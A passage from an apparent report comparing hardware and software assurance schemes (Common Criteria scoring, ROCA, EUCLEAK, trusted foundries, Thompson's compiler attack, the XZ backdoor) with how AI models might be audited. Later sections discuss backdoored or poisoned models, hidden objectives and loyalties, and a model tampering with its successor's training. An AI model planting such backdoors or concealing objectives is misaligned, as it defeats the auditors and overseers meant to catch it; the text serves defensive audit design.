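For the vulnerability analysis, evaluators look for weaknesses, think up attacks that might exploit them, try the attacks where necessary, and score those that work. CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) bases the score on five factors: the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, their knowledge of the product, their window of opportunity and their equipment. The points add up to the attack potential:

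- 0 to 9 is basic;
- 10 to 13 is enhanced-basic;
- 14 to 19 is moderate;
- 20 to 24 is high;
- 25 or more is beyond high.

EAL6 and EAL7 require AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding form of vulnerability analysis. A product fails it if any successful attack scores below 25. EAL5 requires AVA_VAN.4, which sets the threshold at 20.

The ROCA flaw in Infineon's chips is a good example because its discoverers published what an attack would cost. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can compute the private key. Infineon's software generated primes with a particular structure, and *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) shows how to exploit it. An attacker needs only the public key, not the chip itself. Breaking a 2048-bit key takes about 141 years on a single processor core, or about 51 days on 1,000 rented cores, at a cost of $20,000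 to $40,000.

The table has two scores for this attack, one for an attacker who has to discover the flaw and one for an attacker who has read the published method. The discoverer's column is based on the assumption that finding the flaw, developing the method and breaking one key took more than six months in total.

| Factor | Points available | Discoverer | Reader of the published method |
|---|---|---|---|
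| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 19 | 7 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 | 4 | 4 |
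| Total | | 29 | 14 |

The discoverer's attack scores 29 points, which is beyond high, so a chip with this flaw could still satisfy AVA_VAN.5. Any total time above four months would give at least 25 points. The reader's attack scores 14 points, which is moderate, so the same chip fails both AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. If the key is 1024 bits, 1,000 cores can break it in little more than two hours, which lowers the reader's total to 7, and the chip fails at every level.

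Both columns describe the same chip and differ only in the attacker's starting point. SecurityWeek reported that, after publication, researchers demonstrated a faster attack than the discoverers had first thought possible. A score therefore describes the attacks known at the time of the evaluation.

The points are also rough. CCMB calls its table a guide, acknowledges that no mathematical proof supports the values, and lets certification bodies adjust them for particular types of technology. Smart-card laboratories use their own version of the table, so the totals above illustrate the method and are not what a laboratory would have recorded for ROCA.

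### Why the score misleads for planted logic

The time factor includes the work of finding a weakness. This makes sense for an outsider who starts with nothing, but someone who plants hidden logic already has the trigger. In the toy processor, an outsider would need centuries to guess the secret number, so a laboratory would treat the attack as infeasible.

The planter only has to load the secret number and read the memory. This takes less than a day, with no expertise, unlimited access and standard equipment, so each of those factors scores 0. The remaining factor is knowledge of the product. Information that a handful of people hold under strict control counts as critical and scores 11, which would make the attack enhanced-basic. Even that score is too high for the planter, who chose the secret, because the points reflect how hard a secret is to obtain.

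An evaluator who knew about the trigger would have to fail the product at EAL4 or above. But evaluators can score only the attacks they have thought of. If they find none below the threshold, a buyer has some evidence of how much effort a stranger would need to break the product, but very little of how much the person who planted the trigger would need.

A planter could go further and replace the comparison with a signature check, as in the 2022 theorem on black-box access. An evaluator who read the circuit description would then find an unexplained check but have no working attack to score. Under the methodology, a known weakness that the assumed attacker cannot exploit is a residual vulnerability, which does not cause the product to fail. A competent evaluator would surely ask what the check was for, but the attack-potential calculation gives no particular reason to do so.

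The standard relies mainly on site controls, which begin at EAL3, to protect against insiders. The developer runs these controls and also writes most of the documents that the laboratory reads. The controls are a reasonable defence against a rogue employee, but a poor one if the company itself wants to hide something.

### Flaws that passed evaluation

The record of certified chips suggests that accidental flaws can also survive for years. The ROCA flaw was present from at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5+. Nemec and colleagues found it by statistically analysing many keys that the chips had generated, without taking a chip apart or reading any source code. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be 100 to 1,000 times higher. Evaluators at EAL5 have the design and the implementation, so they had far better access than the people who found the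 flaw.

The flaw described in *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) lasted even longer. It was in the Infineon chip inside the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. The chip signs messages with a long-term secret key, and each signature also needs a fresh secret number. The time taken by one step of the calculation varied slightly with that number. After measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, Roche could recover the number, use it to compute the long-term key and clone the device. The computation took about 24 hours, and Roche expects better engineering to bring it below one hour.

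Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, the chips and the faulty part of their software went through about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for the modules that protect a computer's start-up and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest. They also went through almost 30 reviews to keep existing certificates valid.

The practical danger was limited. An attacker had to get hold of the device, and Roche's equipment was worth €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. Roche considers it safer to log in with an affected key than without one. Kondziela (2025) notes in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that Infineon has since patched the software and that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are no longer vulnerable.

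The 80 evaluations were probably not 80 independent searches. The standard lets laboratories reuse earlier results, and an evaluator who knows that others have approved a piece of software has less reason to start again. Still, several teams with high-level access presumably had the chance to notice that a calculation's timing depended on a secret, a flaw that nobody had hidden. Someone planting malicious logic who knew how laboratories work would try to make it harder to find, so evaluations will probably find planted flaws no more often than accidental ones.

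Defenders of certification can answer that a certificate was never a guarantee that a product has no flaws. As Patel notes, the claim does not cover features outside the boundary, other configurations or later versions. This answers many complaints about certified products, especially from buyers who had not read the security target.

It is less convincing for EUCLEAK. Such a chip's main purpose is to keep a key secret from someone who holds it, and evaluations at AVA_VAN.5 are supposed to establish resistance to attackers with high attack potential. The best defence, based on the ROCA scores, is that discovering a new attack may score more than 25 points even if repeating it takes very little effort. That may well make the certificate's wording defensible, but it would not have helped customers once the method was public.

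### Where evaluations go wrong

Patel's study, from October 2026, looks at the work inside the laboratory. It sorts recurring failures into nine classes:

- a badly drawn boundary;
- a product that cannot meet its protection profile;
- claims that do not match the product's behaviour;
- inadequate records;
- cryptography that the vendor bought and does not fully understand;
- uneven test coverage;
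- shallow vulnerability analysis;
- unusable instructions;
- changes after certification.

Patel traces seven of the classes to decisions that a product team could have made differently. The other two, vulnerability analysis and changes after certification, come from the evaluation model. The study draws on public documents and one evaluator's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Patel does not estimate how often each failure occurs, and acknowledges having the least hands-on experience with vulnerability analysis.

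A laboratory can easily catch some of the failures. For example, a standard test will show that a device offers only nine sets of encryption algorithms when its security target lists twelve. Uneven coverage is harder for outsiders to see. Some requirements concern what a device does when something breaks, such as its source of random numbers. If the laboratory cannot cause the failure from outside the device, the vendor may supply a special build that allows it, and the laboratory then tests a product slightly different from the one on sale. The certificate records a pass in either case, so a buyer cannot tell from it which build was tested.

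Vulnerability analysis is the class that matters most for hidden logic. In evaluations based on US-style protection profiles, the laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities and tests any ideas the search suggests, assuming an attacker with basic attack potential. A planted trigger will not be in a public database. The methodology can direct evaluators to search, form hypotheses and test them, but, as Patel points out, it has no work step for finding an unknown flaw. How deeply evaluators look depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time.

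### Who pays the laboratory

That discretion is one reason the choice of laboratory matters. The vendor selects and pays the laboratory. Critics such as Anderson and Fuloria (2009) and Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), whose arguments Patel summarises, see this as a structural conflict of interest. A vendor wants its certificate quickly and cheaply, and a laboratory that regularly finds awkward problems may lose customers to one that doesn't. The critics' standard example is a certified device for entering bank-card PINs, which researchers defeated by making a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. The people who relied on the device could not see its certification report.

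A national certification body reviews the laboratories' work. CCMB's methodology requires evaluators to keep records detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct what they did, and it allows the certification body to confirm or reject the laboratory's verdict. A laboratory that passed products without testing them would therefore run a serious risk of discovery.

Oversight by the national bodies works best where the methodology prescribes the work. A reviewer can check that a laboratory ran each required test on the right version and that the results support the verdict, but noticing an attack that nobody tried is much harder. This oversight is therefore fairly good at addressing the concern that laboratories cut corners, but less so the concern that they lack a reason to search beyond the required tests. Money is probably not the only reason laboratories miss attacks, though. Roche, who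 attacks such chips for a living, describes the laboratories that evaluate them as highly skilled, yet they missed EUCLEAK.

AI audits will start with the same arrangement. The Illinois law has developers commission their own auditors. It forbids developers to make payment depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

### What an AI auditor could take over

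Stating a scope would work for AI models with little change. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to summarise patients' notes. A security target could identify one set of weights by a cryptographic fingerprint, along with the instructions, filters and tools that the hospital will use with those weights. It could list poisoned fine-tuning data from an outside supplier as a threat, and state the assumption that hospital staff do not change the instructions. Readers would then see that the audit did not consider tampering by the developer's employees, or what the same weights might do with internet access.

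The Common Criteria's ban on assumptions about the product would also be useful in AI audits. An auditor may assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. Because this assumption is about the product, the auditor would have to support it with evidence or leave it out of the argument.

Auditors would need to add an assumption about the developer's honesty. A security target has no obvious place for it, because the assumptions there concern the place where the customer uses the product. Yet much of the evidence comes from the developer. The developer of an AI model may control every record of the training run, so auditors should state in their report whether their conclusion depends on the developer's honesty.

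AI audits can also use graded levels of evidence, as the AI assurance levels proposed in January 2026 illustrate. An auditor could begin with queries and public documents, much as at EAL1, then ask for the developer's test results, inspect security at the training site, and finally obtain the weights and training code. A buyer who knew the level would know roughly what the auditor had seen.

Besides offering access, however, the higher EALs require a series of descriptions, from the functional specification through the modular design to the implementation, and an evaluator can compare each with the next. The last is the implementation representation. CCMB reproduces the standard's definition of it as the least abstract description of the security functions, the one used to create them without further design work. For a chip or a program, someone wrote that description to carry out a design,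 so any part of it with no counterpart in the design is suspicious.

The weights of a model could count as its implementation representation, since a computer runs them as they are. But no design document states what a given group of weights should do, so an unexplained group is normal. Researchers can try to work out what the group does, but a description derived from the weights cannot reveal a departure from the developer's intentions the way an independent design can. The training code does have a design, and an auditor can usefully check the code against it. This check shows whether the developer trained the model as planned, but not what the model learned.

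A formal claim is even harder to make. For the toy processor, an engineer can state in logic that no program without the right privilege ever reads the reserved memory, and can then try to prove it. There is no accepted way to state formally that "the model has no hidden objective". Doing so would require defining, in terms of weights and calculations, what it is for a model to have an objective and what makes an objective hidden. Even for a classifier, Patel finds it unclear what a requirement should assert or how a laboratory would test it. Patel observes that protection profiles work because a tester can check their listed requirements one by one, whereas a machine-learning component has a learned function and fails in ways that people discover rather than specify.

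Attack potential transfers partly to AI audits. It would suit a claim about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. An auditor could report that experts with a given amount of time and access found no jailbreak that worked reliably, and the five factors would make such reports easier to compare. The score would mislead for a planted backdoor, as it would for one in a chip. It would hardly make sense for an objective that arose in training, because there is no attacker whose time or equipment an auditor could count.

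A certificate for a model would also become outdated quickly, because it applies to a fixed version and the version changes whenever the weights do. Customers of certified products already have to choose between installing a security patch and keeping the version that the laboratory examined. Patel notes that with weekly or daily releases, an evaluation that takes months would certify a version long out of date. One proposal is to certify the process that produces the versions and examine only samples of them. This would provide considerably weaker assurance against backdoors, since an attacker needs to alter only one version, which may not be in the sample.

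## Vetting the manufacturer: the US trusted foundry programme

A Common Criteria laboratory may study a chip's design closely, but someone could still alter the design before the factory makes the chip. The US Department of Defense tries to reduce this risk by vetting the companies and people who handle its custom chips.

The US government once had its own chip factory, which National Semiconductor ran on secured federal land. It closed because it had become obsolete and cost too much without commercial customers (Glum, 2024, *Trusted Access to Microelectronics*). The Department of Defense and the National Security Agency (NSA) later set up the trusted foundry programme. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, a 2023 National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) conference presentation, dates the programme to 2003, while Glum dates it to 2004. IBM signed one contract to guarantee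 access to a then state-of-the-art US factory and another to provide security there. Around 2007, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) began to accredit other companies as well, so that a chip could stay with vetted suppliers from design to delivery. By September 2023 it had accredited 83 suppliers, 16 of them foundries.

### What a supplier has to show

A supplier needs premises and staff that the government has investigated and cleared for classified work. It also needs a quality system, controls on changes to designs and processes, a written chain-of-custody plan, and internal and external audits, according to NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024). DMEA reviews each accreditation every year.

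Foundries often advertise "Category 1A" accreditation. In its *Accreditation of Trust* (2018) for BAE Systems, DMEA states its confidence in the company's ability to deliver trusted foundry goods and services, and equates Category 1A with the department's Mission Assurance Category 1. That category was for systems so important that losing their integrity or availability would be unacceptable. The label therefore indicates what the chips are suitable for, but not how closely anyone has inspected them. SkyWater Technology (2017) announced that its Minnesota factory had obtained Category 1A accreditation within two weeks of the company's founding. The factory was older than the company, so DMEA could presumably assess the site, but the new owner could hardly have established a record of good conduct in that time.

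The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), better known as Instruction 5200.44, specifies which chips must come from accredited suppliers. It covers custom-designed, custom-manufactured chips for "applicable systems", which include national security systems and others that officials consider critical to military or intelligence missions. It also covers such chips when a supplier tailors them to a specific military use. If no trusted supplier is available, the head of the military service or agency may approve another source after considering the risks.

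### One chip on its way through the scheme

Suppose the army needs a few thousand custom encryption chips for a new radio. The instruction binds the department but not its contractors, so the army's programme office has to write the requirement into the contract. The contractor must then ask for the "trusted flow" at every stage, as *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2022) advises. The contractor can easily get this wrong because accredited factories also do ordinary work. GlobalFoundries, for instance, offers commercial, export-controlled and trusted flows, and only the trusted flow gives the chip the special handling.

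An accredited design house draws the circuit and produces a layout file. A few thousand chips would fill only a small part of a production run, so an accredited aggregator may combine the layout with other customers' designs on a shared wafer, the disc of silicon from which a foundry makes chips. Another accredited firm prepares the data for the masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and a mask maker produces them. The foundry then makes the wafers. Accredited firms test the wafers, cut them into chips, package the chips and test them again. The contractor can deal with each supplier directly or pay an accredited broker to arrange everything.

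At each step, suppliers log the materials and the staff who handle them, and keep the work in someone's sight. They also document every transfer and what finally happened to the materials. The records should show any unexplained gap in custody, such as a box of masks left overnight in a warehouse.

These controls make attacks harder for two of the possible attackers that Dorschel and colleagues list, one who alters the layout file in transit and one who breaks into the foundry's submission portal. They are much weaker against the third, a foundry employee who has permission to work on the files. If that employee has a clearance and swaps some cells during a normal shift, the altered chips will leave the factory with correct paperwork.

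Accreditation is therefore evidence about who had the opportunity to tamper. It may deter an insider, who knows that investigators would have few suspects, but it can't show that no insider tampered. A panel of 27 experts led by the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, likewise wrote that it is reasonable to assume that cleared staff have not subverted fabrication, but impossible to prove it (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*).

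The panel went further, concluding that the trusted foundry mainly protects secrets and assumes, without verifying, that normal commercial practice protects the chips from alteration. DMEA, by contrast, describes trusted sources as preventing tampering. The panel may be slightly too harsh, since access controls that keep out spies also keep out saboteurs. But it is right that nothing in the scheme checks the chips for changes made by insiders.

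Glum, who wants to expand the programme, points out that no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier in over 15 years. This is weak evidence that the programme works, because hidden logic that nobody had triggered would not have been counted, and Glum gives no comparable figure for unaccredited suppliers.

### Chips and stages that the scheme misses

Most military chips are outside the scheme. The Department of Defense (2014) estimated that its custom chips made up about 10% of the logic-bearing chips it used. Most of the others are commercial products, and Coleman's panel found in 2023 that the vast majority of the department's chip purchases still bypassed the trusted supply chain. Concentrating on custom chips makes some sense, because a saboteur who alters one knows it will end up in a weapon or a military radio, whereas a manufacturer of commercial chips usually can't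 tell which ones the military will buy.

The panel also thought the department had concentrated on the wrong stages. It rated the risk of alteration as high in design, packaging, testing after manufacture and configuration, but medium-low in making masks and wafers. It believed an adversary at a modern factory would find it extremely difficult to change a chip or the process without anyone noticing. Recent work on invisible cell swaps gives some reason to doubt this, because a factory's quality checks will not detect anything wrong with a chip that matches an altered layout file.

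### One foundry, several generations behind

The scheme's more advanced chips have depended on a single company. According to Department of Defense budget papers for the 2018 fiscal year, about 30% of major defence programmes relied on the only accredited foundry with state-of-the-art processes. By then IBM had left the business, after paying GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion around 2014 to take over its unprofitable factories. GlobalFoundries had large investors from the United Arab Emirates, so the US committee that reviews foreign investments required a proxy board of approved US citizens to oversee the trusted work.

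In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided not to develop processes smaller than 12 nanometres (nm), because doing so would have required billions of dollars in new investment. The industry names each generation of its technology after a length, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The department could do little about the decision, since governments account for only about 2% of demand for chips. In MeriTalk's *DoD Touts Supply Chain Security Benefits of Zero Trust*, Mark Lewis, a senior Pentagon research official, said that a buyer with only one or two trusted sources is in trouble if they stop manufacturing. The department has nevertheless stayed with GlobalFoundries, which now holds a contract worth up to $3.13 billion, under which DMEA can place orders for ten years.

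DMEA accredited the company's 12 nm process on 31 March 2023, and Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything more advanced. Glum puts the state of the art at 7 nm or smaller. MilitarySpot reported that Lewis said in 2020 that chips from trusted foundries were in some cases two generations behind commercial ones.

This gap slowed a programme to build a chip for military GPS receivers. The receivers needed a process that no accredited supplier offered at the time, and officials refused to waive the rule. The programme's managers therefore had to show that they could protect the chip in other ways at a commercial foundry. They got approval, but gaining access to the technology took more than two years.

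### The case for zero trust

Lewis also objected to the trusted foundry because the biggest threat, he said, often came from "people inside the fence line, behind the guards, who we think we've cleared". His colleague Lisa Porter, then the department's deputy head of research and engineering, had already proposed a different approach. In computer security, "zero trust" means assuming that an intruder is already inside the network and checking each request, instead of trusting everyone behind the firewall. Porter (2019), in *The U.S. Defense Department’s New Thinking on Microelectronics Security*, wanted to treat chip suppliers the same way. She called the trusted foundry model outdated and argued that a security policy that ties the military to old technology does not make it secure. She wanted data to determine how much the department trusts a chip, whatever factory made it.

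The department called its version of this idea microelectronics quantifiable assurance. Chip factories already keep detailed records of their work for quality control, and government analysts would search them for signs of tampering. An unexplained delay, for example, might have given someone time to interfere with a batch. Analysts could also check whether the factory had processed the military's batch differently from others or made more chips than the customer ordered.

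In a pilot called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes, two defence contractors' teams sent three chip designs to two foundries, and all the participants delivered the data the government had requested. Most of the data already existed, according to Coleman's panel, but companies compiled them by hand and in different ways. Their reluctance to share trade secrets was a major barrier. The panel considered the method promising but still a prototype. It objected to the method's name because assurance can only be judged from evidence, not measured.

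The method also relies on trust more than its advocates suggest, because the foundry supplies the records and could edit them to hide something. The records are more useful for catching a rogue employee who cannot alter them, which is the case that clearances handle badly.

NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021) was more cautious, calling zero trust for hardware an unproven concept with unknown costs. Two of its eleven principal authors came from GlobalFoundries, and most of the others came from universities, consultancies and design-software firms. The paper argued that preventing tampering is better than detecting it, because nobody can patch a compromised chip. Monitoring also does not guarantee that any factory will accept the military's small orders. The paper proposed using both approaches and giving accredited suppliers a better risk score. Glum adds that vetting suppliers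 in advance avoids reviews of each finished part, which could delay a programme by years.

GlobalFoundries had its trusted foundry contract to protect, but the argument about patches is sound. The demand for proof is less convincing, because the trusted foundry has never met that standard. In July 2022, a congressional committee noticed the same problem with the department's position that it could not plan a transition until someone had proven the new method at least as protective as the old one. The committee feared that this hurdle was insurmountable because any security model is so hard to prove.

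Coleman's panel called the choice between staff rules and the new method a false dichotomy. Old factories with little automation produce too little data for the new method to add much. At the most advanced factories, machines do most of the handling, so staff rules would be expensive and add little.

### The position in 2026

Current policy largely follows the panel's advice. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (June 2025) lets military buyers use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or other approved methods of managing risk. Evidence-based assurance means justified confidence from a logical evaluation of evidence, including test results, the chip's security features and whether the supplier is accredited. For custom chips, buyers must still use accredited suppliers when they can.

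On 25 August 2026 the NSA published a catalogue of 18 categories of threats to custom chips, along with the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. A chip's assurance level depends on how much harm it could do if subverted. According to Rambus, a chip company that has summarised the guidance, the rule on accredited suppliers still applies unless a programme obtains a waiver, and the guidance recommends extra validation whenever part of a chip's development takes place outside the trusted process.

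NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists best practices at all three levels for field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers configure after buying them. The guidance for custom chips so far covers only the first level, for systems whose failure would reduce a government capability but leave essential ones intact.

The gap to leading-edge processes may also narrow, because DMEA has accredited IBM to provide security services for an advanced manufacturer in the United States. Glum similarly favours light security inside commercial factories over a dedicated factory that would be out of date within a few years.

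### Vetting the people who train a model

An AI developer could adopt most of these controls. An employee who wanted to plant a backdoor might add examples to the training data, edit the training code, choose numbers that are supposed to be random, or replace the finished weights. The company can check the backgrounds of staff who could do these things, keep their number small and log what they do. It can also adopt a two-person rule, which requires a colleague's independent approval for any such change. The foundry employee in the cell-swapping attack needed no accomplice, but under this rule a lone insider would have to recruit or deceive someone.

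How well the rule works depends on whether the second person can understand what they are approving. An experienced engineer can read a 20-line change to the training code, but nobody can read a million new training examples. If 500 of them are poisoned and the reviewer reads 200 at random, the reviewer has about a 10% chance of seeing even one and may not recognise it.

Like the military's commercial chips, text from the public internet comes from people the buyer can't vet. But those people have fewer options than an insider. Kaneko's theorem suggests that anyone who can only supply labelled examples can't plant a cryptographically protected backdoor. Vetting therefore matters most for the employees who control the code, the random numbers and the weights, and there are few enough of them to vet properly.

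An auditor should still be wary of giving much credit for background checks alone. Lewis's warning about cleared staff would apply at least as well to an AI company, where most employees have had less thorough checks than people with security clearances. The auditor could get better evidence by testing the controls. With management's permission, an engineer could try to slip a harmless but unauthorised change into a training run, and the auditor could see whether anyone stopped it. Repeating the test in different parts of the company would show which controls work in practice. The auditor would also need reliable records of the training run to know that the controls were in force at the time.

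Vetting staff does not prevent a hidden objective from arising in training. A company could employ only honest people, have two of them approve every change and still produce a model with such an objective, because the approved training process can create one without anyone intending it. An auditor should therefore count staff vetting as evidence against planted backdoors, but not as evidence against hidden objectives that arise in training.

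A model that a developer uses to write training code or score its successor's outputs is in effect an insider, but background checks cannot cover it. If the model tampered with its successor, it would be planting a backdoor without any person's involvement. Limits on access and independent approval would still help, as long as the second reviewer is not a copy of the same model.

### Who vets the trusted party?

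The US Department of Defense accredits the suppliers in the trusted foundry programme and also buys their chips. Its own forces would suffer if someone had tampered with the chips, so it has a strong reason to want honest vetting. The accreditation might reassure a French ministry buying the same chip about Chinese or Russian sabotage, but hardly about a backdoor planted for the US government, especially as the NSA, which helped to set up the programme, also spies on foreign governments.

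The same difficulty arises with a hidden loyalty, a concealed objective to serve the interests of a particular person, company or government. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company wants its models to favour him in a future dispute with the board or the state. He could order two engineers to make the change together. This would satisfy the two-person rule, but the rule assumes that the two people judge independently, and these two have the same boss.

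A government could vet the engineers instead. It has investigators and legal powers that no private auditor can match, and is probably the best available judge of whether an employee works for a foreign intelligence service. But a security clearance mainly shows that a government trusts someone to serve its interests, so it is no evidence against a loyalty to that government. Secrecy rules might also prevent cleared staff from telling anyone what officials had asked them to do.

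The proxy board at GlobalFoundries suggests a partial remedy. The foreign investors kept their stake, but people they did not control oversaw the sensitive work. An AI company could similarly give control over training access and logs to a body that its executives cannot dismiss. This would protect against the executives, but their power would pass to whoever appoints the body, which in GlobalFoundries' case was the US government.

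A developer could also divide the task among parties that distrust one another, such as an auditor chosen by the company, another chosen by its large customers and a third from a foreign government. Each would need its own access to the logs and the right to report problems publicly. A loyalty that benefited one of them would then stay hidden only if the others missed it or agreed to keep quiet. This is probably the best protection against a dishonest developer or government, but it has serious drawbacks. Each additional auditor could steal the weights or tamper with them, and the auditors may all be relying on records the developer supplied.

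Governments are also unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. DMEA has allowed accreditation only for companies owned and operating in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The Illinois law bans financial ties between developers and auditors but does not address auditors who have a duty to a government, so readers of an audit report would need to know who vetted the auditors as well as who paid them.

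## Checking that the product was built from the reviewed design

Honest, well-vetted staff can still ship a product that differs from the design a laboratory reviewed. Programmers write software as readable source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the machine instructions that customers run. Evaluators mostly read the source code, so their conclusions apply to the executable only if the translation added nothing.

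### Clean source code, malicious program

In his prize lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler can add something to the program it translates. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version translates the next. A compiler can therefore pass on information that no longer appears in its source code. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. A programmer has to write the number into the source code once. After compiling that version, the programmer can replace the number with the symbol itself, because the compiled version already supplies the right value. Later versions inherit the value, although their source code never mentions 11.

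Thompson passed on an attack in the same way. He added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognised the Unix login program and compiled it so that it accepted either the user's password or one that Thompson knew. The other recognised the compiler's source code and inserted both pieces into the new compiler. Thompson compiled this version, installed it and deleted both pieces from the source code. From then on, compiling the clean source code with the installed compiler produced another malicious compiler, which also put the backdoor in the login program.

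*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it. He had also altered the disassembler, the tool programmers would have used to inspect the executable. By his own account, the malicious compiler never left Bell Labs. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-code review protects people from code they did not write themselves, and that the same trick would be even harder to detect in a processor's microcode.

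### Building the program again elsewhere

One defence is to have several people build the program independently. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. The publisher releases the source code and an exact list of tools. Other people then build the program on their own machines and compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. If an intruder has tampered with the publisher's build server, the publisher's copy will differ from everyone else's.

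Ordinary software often fails this test for innocent reasons. Build tools may insert the current date or the name of a folder, so that two untampered builds of the same code differ. The volunteers behind Debian, a widely used version of Linux, have spent more than a decade removing such differences. Their first mass rebuild, in September 2013, found that 24% of packages were reproducible. Fixes to a few shared tools raised the figure to 67% within months, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), and for Debian 13 it is about 96% under controlled conditions. Since 9 May 2026, Debian has barred packages that fail the check from its testing branch, where it prepares the next release, as Rudra (2026) reports in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*.

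The comparison works only if the attacker has not compromised every builder. It also relies on clean tools, because if all the builders use Thompson's compiler, their copies will match and all contain the backdoor.

### Bringing in a second compiler

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, tests the compiler itself. Let s be the compiler's source code and E the executable under suspicion, which the vendor says it made by compiling s with an earlier copy of the same compiler. Write c(s, b) for the result of compiling s with compiler b. The tester needs another compiler, T, from a different origin, and takes three steps:

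1. Compile the source code with the other compiler, to get x = c(s, T).
2. Compile the same source code with the result, to get y = c(s, x).
3. Compare y with E, bit for bit.

The files x and E will differ because different compilers produced them. But if T translated s faithfully and E is also a faithful translation of s, both should behave as s specifies, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Given s as input, x produces y and a faithful E produces another copy of E, so y and E should be identical. If E contains Thompson's additions, y will lack them and the two files will differ. If an older version of the compiler with different source code compiled E, the tester uses that older source code in the first step.

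The method requires compilation to be deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and T to be free of the same attack. T can be slow and basic because it is needed only for this test. Other people can repeat the test with different compilers, and an attacker would have to corrupt all of them, as well as the original, to escape detection. Wheeler proved that the method works under its stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

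The test is practical because it requires the two executables to be identical, which any computer can check. No general method can decide whether two different executables always do the same thing. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code, which someone may have written to look harmless and do harm.

### When the source code exists in two versions

Even careful builders can start from source code that differs from the version reviewers saw. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why remote logins on a test machine had become about half a second slower. He found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package that most versions of Linux include. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan, who had spent about two years gaining the project's trust, had hidden malicious code in files that looked like test data. Those files were in the public repository,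 where developers can review every change, but the script that activated them was only in the release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributors download and build.

A distributor who rebuilt the program from the release archive could have got an exact match that included the backdoor. Building from the repository would have left the malicious code inactive. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but it might not have raised an alarm, because release archives routinely include generated scripts that the repository lacks.

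The XZ backdoor ran only commands signed with a secret key. It was a real example of the trigger described in the 2022 theorem on black-box access, and no tester without the key could feasibly have activated it. Freund noticed it anyway because it took time to run, and the theorem does not cover running time.

### The optional requirement in the Common Criteria

From EAL4 upwards, Common Criteria evaluators check the developer's compiler and other tools, but mainly by reading the documentation to see whether it defines every statement and option clearly. Thompson's compiler could pass this check with an accurate manual. The optional ALC_TDA family of requirements concerns the link between the design files and the product. CCMB's evaluation methodology describes three components, each of which builds on the one before:

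- ALC_TDA.1 requires the developer to record a unique identifier for each design file used in generating the product, protect this list from alteration and be able to trace the product back to it.
- ALC_TDA.2 requires the list to match the developer's inventory of design files.
- ALC_TDA.3 concerns a second copy of the product, regenerated from another copy of the listed files. The developer has to explain any functional differences between this copy and the original, and the evaluator checks that the explanation covers every visible difference.

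The first two components make honest mistakes easier to find but offer less protection against a dishonest developer, who could record one set of files and build from another. ALC_TDA.3 is a real test, but it is weaker than a reproducible build because it accepts differences the developer can explain. It also does not require a second compiler, so Thompson's compiler would insert the backdoor in both copies.

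For a chip, the methodology suggests comparing the two copies under a microscope and assuming that they function the same if they look the same. The invisible cell swaps by Dorschel and colleagues are a counterexample. A foundry that received an altered layout file might also make the second chip from it.

### Ten years of trying to match Huawei's code

Britain tried to make this link for telecoms equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They examined the source code of products used in British networks. From 2014, a board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) or its predecessor oversaw the centre's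 work.

The centre first tried to match source code to products in 2011. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later explained that the attempt failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei sent everything again by December 2017, and all the new packages contained more code than before, which means cleared experts had been reviewing incomplete source code for years.

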